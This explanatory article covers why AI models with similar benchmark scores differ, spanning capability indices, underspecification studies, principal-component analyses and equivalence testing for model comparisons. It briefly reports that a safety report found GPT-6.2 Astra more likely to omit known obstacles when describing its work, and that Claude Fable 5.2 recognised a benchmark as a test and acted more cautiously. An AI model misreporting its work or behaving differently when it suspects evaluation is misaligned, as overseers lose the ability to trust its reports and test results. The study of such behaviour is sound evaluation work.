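# Why AI models with the same benchmark score behave differently, and how far the difference can be measured

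## What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers, buyers and independent evaluators use benchmarks to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a large body of writing and that companies then train further to answer questions, write software and do office work. A benchmark score counts a model's successes on the benchmark's tasks. Two models can reach the same count by succeeding on different tasks, and the count records almost nothing about how a model writes or what it does when a task goes wrong.

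### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The two models at the top of the rankings in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had close scores, but people who used them described them very differently. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on other companies' models, publishes a ranking called the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Astra second, behind Fable and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The Japanese report Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the totals as 65 for Fable and 62 for Astra, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The two models also have the same list prices, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one).

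The three-point lead depends on that reasoning setting, usually called effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models, ran OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release in the newsletter thezvi, reported that Fable at xhigh scores 62, which ties it with Astra. His earlier review of Fable gives the same score for "high", so the exact level is somewhat uncertain. Either way, the tie compares Fable below its maximum effort with Astra at its maximum.

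According to thezvi, Astra also matches Fable on a second index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The Fable review put Fable at 173.4, with Gemini 4 Carbon next at 169.8. These totals alone give little basis for choosing between Fable and Astra.

Every, a company that publishes reviews of AI products, gave Astra to a team of about thirty who tried it on their own coding, writing and design work. As quoted in thezvi, Every reported that nobody on the team loved the model and that nobody who tried it switched back to it. The testers called it "a real step back for writing", found its designs strong but all alike, and complained that it stopped too soon when they asked for a complete piece of software. Every had praised the previous Astra in September, so a general distaste for OpenAI's models doesn't explain these complaints.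 Parrott, who wrote the September review, recounted that the model had drafted it in one go and that her colleague Dan Shipper thought she had written the draft herself.

Users with hard technical problems were much happier. One had spent two months on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and told Mowshowitz that Astra got it finished. Another found Astra "very impressive" at proofs that Opus could not manage, and a third said it made faster progress than Fable on logic-heavy problems. Only the third report compares Astra directly with Fable, and all three come from people who volunteered their opinions, so they are weak evidence about users in general. Mowshowitz judged the overall response mostly negative. He concluded that Astra has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", meaning that it solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out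 what the user wanted.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra and the cheaper Sol as a new standard for professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* quotes the company's description of Astra's prose as "more direct and specific, with fewer generic takeaways and less filler". Some users agreed, including one of Mowshowitz's correspondents, who rated Astra equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence, worse in judgement and "much stronger at writing clearly". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on release that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with".

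Nearly all of these people could be right. OpenAI's claim is about work documents such as slides, spreadsheets and memos, where readers want the point quickly. Every's testers publish essays and reviews for a living, and a model that has learned to cut everything except the point may well be worse at those. Both kinds of work are called "writing", and neither index measures the difference between them.

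### From one item to an index

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is one question or task. A scoring rule turns the model's response to an item into a mark. When marks are either right or wrong, the model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Most people picture accuracy when they read a benchmark result.

Many current benchmarks use stricter or looser scoring rules than that. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI in which models answer professional questions about 100 long documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a task counts toward the headline score only if the response meets every criterion that applies to it, so a response that misses one criterion scores the same as a blank one. GPT-6 Astra led under this rule with 33.2%, against 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. With partial credit, both scores would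 probably be far higher, and the gap might shrink or reverse, because a model that is nearly right on most tasks gains more from partial credit than one that meets all the criteria on some tasks and almost none on the rest.

Some tasks have no correct answer to check against. In AA-3D, a test of interactive three-dimensional scenes, people vote for the better of two models' results, and the votes determine each model's rating. Artificial Analysis reported ratings of 1318 for Astra and 1271 for Fable. If these ratings follow the usual Elo formula, the 47-point gap means voters would prefer Astra's scene in about 57 of 100 comparisons and Fable's in about 43.

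An aggregate score combines results from many items or many benchmarks. One that combines benchmarks is a capability index, and its makers must decide which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average. Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single ability for each AI model. Both methods give each AI model one number, however much its results vary across benchmarks.

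The predecessors of Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 showed how much hangs on the selection. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, followed Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra through three versions of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis published within about a week in September 2026:

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
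| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

The set of tests changed that week. For version 4.2, the firm added new evaluations and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that no longer separated the best models. Artificial Analysis announced that version 4.3 moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and added a test of workflow automation. According to TRT Haber, Astra was stronger at those two kinds of work, while Fable led on knowledge and scientific computing. The five-point difference became a tie, but the tied score doesn't reflect the models' different strengths or costs. At that score, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63.

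A test's conditions need as much attention as its contents. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. IBTimes UK noted that Astra ran at xhigh and Fable at max, which if anything favoured Fable, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. Those nine tasks make up 7.4% of the test, so they could have contributed between 0 and 7.4 points to Fable's score on the full set, a wider range than the lead OpenAI reported.

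### How a model gets its abilities and habits

A benchmark score measures a finished model, which is built in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token in a vast quantity of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Larger models generally absorb more facts and patterns. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders often guess them from price and speed, though neither is a reliable guide.

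A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training by showing it good responses, rewarding outputs that people or automatic graders prefer, and letting it practise on tasks with checkable results. Much of what users call a model's personality comes from this stage, including how long its answers are and how readily it asks before acting. Developers can also change some of this afterwards through instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes two OpenAI guides, one for GPT-6 Astra, which tended towards lists and tables, and one for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". A developer who reuses an old instruction to be concise may therefore get terser answers than intended.

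Two further techniques produce small models that keep much of a large model's score. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A competitor can attempt this without permission through a public service, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes an OpenAI safety report that mentions stronger protections against it. Compression shrinks a finished model, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits or by deleting parameters that seem to contribute little. Developers usually check the result of either technique against benchmarks, so they are more likely to preserve the benchmark score than behavior the benchmarks don't cover.

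### Four things that "behaviour" can mean

The claim that two models with the same score behave differently can mean any of four things, and a test that detects one can miss the other three.

Two models with the same score may get different items right. Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 clearly differ in this way, at least at the level of whole subjects. In results from Artificial Analysis, Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research workflows, while Fable leads on a test of physics reasoning and a test of factual knowledge. To find such differences within a single benchmark, an evaluator needs to compare both models' results on every item, because totals don't show which items each model got right. Even when the totals are tied, the evaluator needs a statistical analysis before calling the models equal.

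Two models with the same average score can differ in dependability, which is whether a model that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again. Language models usually involve some randomness, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose that two models both average 60% on a benchmark. The first always solves the same 60% of the items and never solves the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of solving each item at every attempt. If the evaluator asks each question five times and counts only the items that a model gets right every time, the first model still scores 60%, but the second scores about 8% (0.6 to the fifth power). This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to hand over a task and stop checking it. OpenAI published a figure of this kind for Astra, which according to IBTimes UK answered 62.5% of the questions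 correctly on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Measuring dependability takes repeated attempts, and preferably several wordings of the same question.

Every's testers and OpenAI disagreed about a model's style of expression. Two correct answers can differ in length, tone, order and tact, but a scoring rule that checks only the answer gives them the same mark. A program can measure some of these differences, such as the number of lists or the average sentence length. Judging the quality of the prose requires readers, who should not know which model wrote each answer and will still disagree.

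The remaining sense concerns what a model does when it has a choice. A model that can't answer a factual question may guess or admit ignorance, and plain accuracy treats a wrong guess and an honest "I don't know" alike. Artificial Analysis therefore reports the tendency to guess separately, and for Astra at max effort it was 59%. A model also has a choice about what to disclose when it reports on finished work. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, the new Astra was similar to the old one on most tests of this sort but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

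Choices of this kind are hard to grade because people disagree about which option is better. The research firm SemiAnalysis, also quoted in thezvi, gave Astra 37.6% on the alignment portion of the GDPx benchmark, where Fable scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and kept personal data private. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide says that Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It seems quite possible that this same behavior earned Astra credit on GDPx and led Every's testers to complain that it stopped too soon.

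To measure a tendency of this kind, an evaluator has to build a situation in which the model can act in several ways and watch which it chooses, but the model may notice that it is being tested. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business that the company Andon Labs uses as a test, Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark by name. According to thezvi, it suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed small and cautious orders, and paid 40% more for its goods. Andon Labs thought that the caution partly explained the poor result. The test can't show whether Fable would be as timid with a real shop, which would give it less reason for suspicion.

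## Why models with the same score can behave differently

A developer trains a language model on one set of examples and tests it on another, usually similar set. If many different models would do equally well on all these examples, they may still respond differently to other kinds of input. Which of these models the developer ends up with is more or less accidental, and the developer can't tell from the test score which one it is. Machine learning researchers call this condition underspecification, and it can make two models differ without anyone intending it. Developers also make their models differ on purpose, and outsiders often can't tell whether a difference was intended.

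### Many models fit the same examples

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, including 5 and 5 as well as 9 and 1. Both pairs pass a check of the sum alone, though their products are 25 and 9. A second equation could leave only one solution. But nobody can write enough examples to specify what a language model should do with every possible request, so some of its behaviour always depends on something other than the examples.

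Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a death agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of them usually fit the data within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and no two shared more than one variable. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

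Breiman was concerned with explanation, since a good fit can't show which variables matter if another equation fits equally well using different ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the Rashomon effect as the existence of many different but equally good models. For someone choosing between AI models, the problem is that two equations that agree on the old data can give different answers for a new patient with unusual measurements.

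*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to how developers build and check modern systems. A developer chooses a type of model and a training set, and the training procedure searches for parameter values that give a low average error. The developer then measures the error on held-out examples, which come from the same source but weren't used in training. A low error there is evidence that the model will perform well on average on more examples from that source. This evidence is equally strong for every model with the same held-out error, even if the models have learned different rules. Which model the developer gets can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the initial parameter values.

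D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The researchers call this kind of evaluation a stress test, because it checks a specific property that the ordinary test leaves out.

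The spread matters more here than the fall in the mean. Sometimes models learn a bad rule from their training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Models trained on those pictures would all tend to learn that rule and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. The ResNet copies had identical training data but still differed on pixelated images, so the data must have been compatible with several rules.

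BiT, a larger image model trained on more data, was much more accurate on pixelated images, at 55.5%, and had less spread. But on images with altered contrast, its spread was more than twice that of ResNet-50. Scale therefore improved the average without removing the differences between copies. The researchers also trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. These copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, so a hospital with that camera could not have used the standard score to choose a good copy.

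### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known language experiment on this question used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained model and used the same training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial parameters of the small final layer that outputs the judgment.

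Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs. The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic test they had designed to catch a shortcut. A model can do well on many ordinary pairs by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. This assumption fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but describe different visits.

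On pairs like that one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The average was 19%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut, while a few had learned something closer to grammar. Every copy scored at least 93% on the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so a tester who used only those pairs would have seen almost no difference between copies. All the copies did badly on some constructions, such as misleading passive sentences, where the highest score was 4%.

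McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can stop at many points with about equally low error, and that small accidents decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study by Juneja and colleagues of the same 100 copies, which gave this some support. If each setting of the parameters is a place on a map and the error is its height, the copies that used grammar lay in a different valley from those that used the shortcut. This suggests that the two groups learned distinct solutions, rather than the same skill to different degrees.

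Chance differences in training can also affect how strongly a model associates occupations with women or men. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times, then trained 20 models from each version to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings agreed with human ratings about equally well. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who checked only agreement with human ratings could have released a model from either end of that range.

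These experiments are old, and the BERT models are tiny by current standards. A current model would probably get the doctor and lawyer example right every time. The experiments are still useful because they isolate the effect of chance, which is hard to do with a leading model because training one a hundred times would cost far too much. It is therefore unclear how much the seed alone matters at that scale. Differences between separately developed models of similar accuracy are well documented, though. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that such models gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark.

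### What developers do differently

Unlike McCoy and colleagues, two companies never hold everything constant when they train their models. They start with different text. One may include more computer code, and another more scientific papers or more text in languages other than English, so their models can have different strengths even when their total scores match. Developers also filter their data for quality, and a filter that removes informal or repetitive pages may unintentionally remove text in a dialect or on a specialist subject. A benchmark without items on that dialect or subject won't detect the effect.

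Post-training adds differences that companies intend. A developer who wants a model for unattended office work may reward it for finishing the task, while a developer worried about serious mistakes may reward it for asking before it acts. Both models will score well on questions with a single right answer, where asking first makes no difference. Post-training also creates some habits by accident. If the people who grade responses prefer long answers because they look thorough, the model will learn to write long answers.

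Training can also prepare a model for a particular benchmark, deliberately or by accident. A company may give its model thousands of practice problems in the benchmark's style, and copies of the actual items may get into the training text by mistake. If one model scores 70% after such practice and another scores 70% without it, the second will probably do better on a new problem that needs the same skill in an unfamiliar form. Practice can be legitimate, since the skill may be exactly what customers want, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model will perform outside the benchmark.

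Distillation is another source of underspecification. The smaller model learns to match the larger one on prompts the developer chose, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they agree on other prompts. The smaller model may also have less room for rare facts. That difference would come from size rather than distillation, so it needs a separate comparison.

### Epoch's search for a second dimension

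If developers' choices matter, they should leave a pattern in benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, 2025) looked for one using principal component analysis. The method starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining spread while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component would account for all the variation if every benchmark ranked the models identically and by the same margins, while no component would stand out if the benchmarks were unrelated.

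Burnham found that the first component of the Epoch Capabilities Index data accounted for about half the variation. All the weights he listed for it were positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it is good at most things. He called this component general capability, and it is roughly what a capability index measures.

The second component had both positive and negative weights, which means that it contrasts one group of benchmarks with another. The largest were these:

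| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball in a picture will fall | −0.28 |
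| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham thought a high score on the component described a model good at multi-step work with tools and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague he showed this description to said it was Claude. The five models that scored highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

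The evidence for the second component is weak. Burnham compared his components with those from random tables of the same shape, a procedure called parallel analysis. The first was far larger than chance would produce, but the second was borderline. The table also had many empty cells, because few models take every benchmark. Burnham dropped models with fewer than eight scores and filled each remaining gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This may make a model look more like its neighbours than it is. It could exaggerate the general component or tighten the clustering of one company's models, and the published result doesn't show how much it did either.

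Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided the problem by using only model configurations that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks (a configuration is a model at one effort setting). A July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis results contained 96 of these. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in their scores, and parallel analysis supported only one dimension. This doesn't quite refute Claudiness, because the benchmarks included no vision test and so could not have shown a contrast between tool use and vision.

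Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three separate factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared under methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Still, it suggests that scores contain some real structure that a single number doesn't capture, even when that structure is too weak to pass the usual test for a second dimension.

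Other analyses find different shares for the first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The share depends on the models, the tests and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that principal components include the quirks of individual benchmarks, such as an odd answer format, whereas a factor model treats them as separate errors.

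The range of release dates also makes the first component look stronger. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields and 0.79 within the same field, but notes that including models released years apart raises these correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. That factor is much less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

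Two models with the same index score have roughly the same position on the first component. Any remaining differences between them lie in the other components and in the quirks of single benchmarks. A component that accounts for a small share of the variation among all models can therefore account for much of the difference between these two. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a component with only 3.8% of the variation separated models built for code from general-purpose ones. Given one model of each type, this component would put them in the right order about 94% of the time.

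*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field.

### The deep and contingent readings

Burnham asked why one component accounts for so much of the variation in scores, and offered two possible answers. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem to have little in common, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. On the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for work on all of these abilities.

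Both readings predict the same strong correlations, but they differ about work that no benchmark covers. If the deep reading is right, two models with the same score should also be about equal at that work. If the contingent reading is right, each will have gaps wherever its developer didn't invest, and a buyer can't see those gaps from the score.

Burnham thought that Claudiness counted slightly in favour of the contingent reading, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming with tools and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He also noted that developers were spending heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if models improved in those industries without them. This isn't decisive either, because practice in one industry might improve performance in others.

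He proposed finding an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and checking whether its scores followed general capability. A close match would favour the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which distorts the sample. A developer could run a more direct test by giving extra programming training to one of two identical models and comparing them on mathematics, vision and law. Improvement in all of these would support the deep reading.

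Epoch returned to Claude in May 2026 with *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, which found that the advantage in software engineering had persisted through most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics seemed to be narrowing, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index on the mathematics version. Anthropic may have begun to invest in mathematics, as the contingent reading would suggest, or the models' mathematics may have improved as part of a general improvement. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing what Anthropic trained on.

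The ADeLe Team, the researchers behind a rival evaluation method, criticised this way of looking for abilities in a 2026 post that names Burnham's analysis. Component analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the table differ in it. For example, nearly every leading model writes grammatical English, so grammar would not appear as a component, however much each model depends on it. The components also change as new models replace old ones, and Burnham's choice of benchmarks leaned towards reasoning and mathematics. The criticism seems right, so his first component can't establish that models have only one important ability.

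The team's alternative defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task requires. It matches these ratings to a model's past results to predict which new tasks the model will get right. On unfamiliar types of task, the predictions for 15 models scored between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These predictions are useful, but the models are now old, and the researchers chose the 18 abilities themselves rather than deriving them from the data.

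*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (September 2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, kept Epoch's general approach but allowed four abilities instead of one. The analysts named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one. However, only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and repeated runs found different sets of abilities unless the analysts added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the last. The table also included groups of human test-takers, and some puzzles that are easy for people are hard for models, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the human scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using more than one ability than for using these particular four.

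### What makes models alike

Other pressures can make models from rival companies behave alike. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar network designs and compete on many of the same benchmarks. When a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, it may pick up that model's mistakes and turns of phrase along with its skills.

Even the BERT copies, known for their differences, behaved very similarly on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues found that two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 items right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 items probably have mistakes in the answer key, while others required counting or everyday knowledge, such as how long a forearm is.

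How alike models are depends on the task. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that seven language models gave the same texts on a range of qualities. For sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), a single component accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, compared with an average of 60% across all the qualities. Changing models partway through a project may therefore make little difference if the project measures sentiment, but it could alter the results considerably if the project measures something else. The only way to find out is to run both models on a sample of the project's texts.

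## Comparing two models question by question

An evaluator who runs two models on the same questions can compare their answers one by one. The comparison is useful only if the differences come from the models and not from the software that ran them and scored their answers, so the evaluator starts by checking the test conditions.

### Making the runs comparable

On tasks with many steps, a model's score depends heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. A ten-point gap between two models with different scaffolds could therefore come entirely from the scaffolds. An evaluator comparing models should use the same simple scaffold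 for both. A buyer choosing between finished products may prefer to test each model in the scaffold its developer sells with it, but the result then measures the model and scaffold together.

The provider, the company whose servers run the model, matters most for open models, because many companies offer them. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers refused requests when they were busy, returned empty responses or cut answers short, and Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers for this test. With one provider, the effort setting never reached the model, so the model did equally well at low, medium and high effort. Errors were more common with newer models, which are the ones people most want to compare. An evaluator can catch many of these problems by counting empty responses, cut-off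 answers and error messages.

Giving two models the same limit on response length can distort a comparison, even if the limit looks sensible, because it can penalise the model that writes more before it answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.18%. With a limit of 256 tokens, it reached the limit on 59.2% of the problems and scored 51.55%. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode and kept the 256-token limit, the reasoning used up the available tokens and the score fell to 8.4%.

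Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026), who changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model. One model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines. Some of the variation came from default settings that a user could correct, and some from small numerical differences.

After a model responds, another program has to find the final answer in its text, and the rule that program uses can change the score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 1,000 GSM8K problems. A strict rule looked for a number directly after four hash marks, but the model often put a dollar sign in between. The rule rejected 617 responses, of which 336 were correct according to another extraction program. A more flexible rule raised the reported accuracy on the same responses from 23.2% to 56.6%.

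Flexible rules are not always better. When Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B's answers in three ways, the strict hash-mark rule gave 87.87%, close to the 90.37% from taking the last number in the response. A loose rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave only 54.59%. Applying the same rule to both models is not enough either, since one may write dollar signs and the other not. The evaluator has to read a sample of each model's responses that were marked wrong.

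Some settings change many answers while barely changing the total. Singh turned off Qwen2.5-1.5B's chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, and ran the model on 400 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The score rose by 4.5 points, from 41.5% to 46%, but the marks changed on 84 questions, with 51 answers going from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong. Compressing the same model changed the marks on about as many. Anyone who tested one model with the template and another without it could easily mistake the effect of the formatting for a difference between the models.

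### Testing a tie

Two comparable runs can still get the same score by chance. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant because the benchmark has only 198 questions. Scores from repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much.

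A result like this doesn't show that the set-ups are equivalent. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if there were no real difference. If the gap isn't surprising, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a difference of five points. A benchmark with only ten questions, for example, would rarely detect a difference between any two decent models, even if one were better.

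An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models' true accuracies differ by at least a chosen margin, and requires evidence against it. The evaluator sets the margin to the largest difference in accuracy that would not matter for their purpose. The standard method, which Singh recommends, uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out that model A is better than model B by the margin or more, and the other checks the same for B over A. The models are judged equivalent only if the data rule out both. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

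The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it would be easy to pick one just wide enough for the models to pass. No formula gives the right margin, because it depends on how the model will be used. A two-point difference may be trivial for a tool that suggests headlines and far too large for one that checks drug doses.

The number of items needed depends on churn, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right. For each item, let *d* be 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of *d* is the difference between the scores. Its square is 1 on exactly the items that count towards churn, so if the models are truly equal in accuracy, the variance of *d* equals the churn *c*. Over *n* items, the standard error of the difference is then √(*c*/*n*). Singh's formula for the number of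 items follows from this:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *c* / *m*²

Here *m* is the margin, 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test, and 0.842 is meant to give two equal models an 80% chance of passing. With churn of 12% and a margin of two percentage points, *n* = 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.0004, or about 1,855 items.

The figure of 1,855 items is somewhat too low, because 0.842 gives an 80% chance when only one test has to succeed, and here both must. With 1,855 items, the standard error is 0.80 points, so the 90% interval extends 1.32 points either side of the observed difference. The interval fits inside a two-point margin only if the observed difference is smaller than 0.68 points, which happens about 60% of the time when the models are equal. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula gives an 80% chance of passing both tests and raises the requirement to about 2,570 items. This still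 assumes that the models are exactly equal. If the true difference is one point, showing that it is less than two takes far more items.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, so supporting a claim that two models are equal within one point takes a very large number of items. The evaluator needs far fewer if they keep each model's result on every item and compare the models item by item. Singh calculates that treating the two runs as unrelated samples would raise the typical requirement from 1,855 items to 7,722. This is because two similar models succeed and fail on mostly the same items, and these items add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference.

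For a given margin, the number of items needed depends on churn, not on how hard the benchmark is. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found median churn of 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on the harder GPQA. For a two-point margin, the formula above gives 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. Models from different companies will often differ on more items than a model and its compressed copy. At 30% churn, the corrected formula gives about 6,400 items.

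Small benchmarks can't show that two models are closely tied. Suppose two models get the same score on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with churn of 20%. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the 90% interval for the difference in scores runs from about −5 to +5 points. The models could be equal, or one could be several points better, and the evaluator can't tell which from this result.

Published claims of equivalence seldom include enough information for readers to check them. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original, taken from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documents. The claims may well be true, but an outsider can't test them because none came with a margin stated in advance or with the results on individual items for its tasks. Eleven gave enough information for a rough calculation, and ten of those were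 based on enough items for a two-point margin.

### Counting disagreements

Passing an equivalence test shows only that two models have similar accuracy. If each gets 70 of 100 items right, they may have solved the same 70. They may also have as few as 40 in common, if their 30 wrong answers each fall on different items. Churn, the share of items that only one model gets right, is 0% in the first case and 60% in the second.

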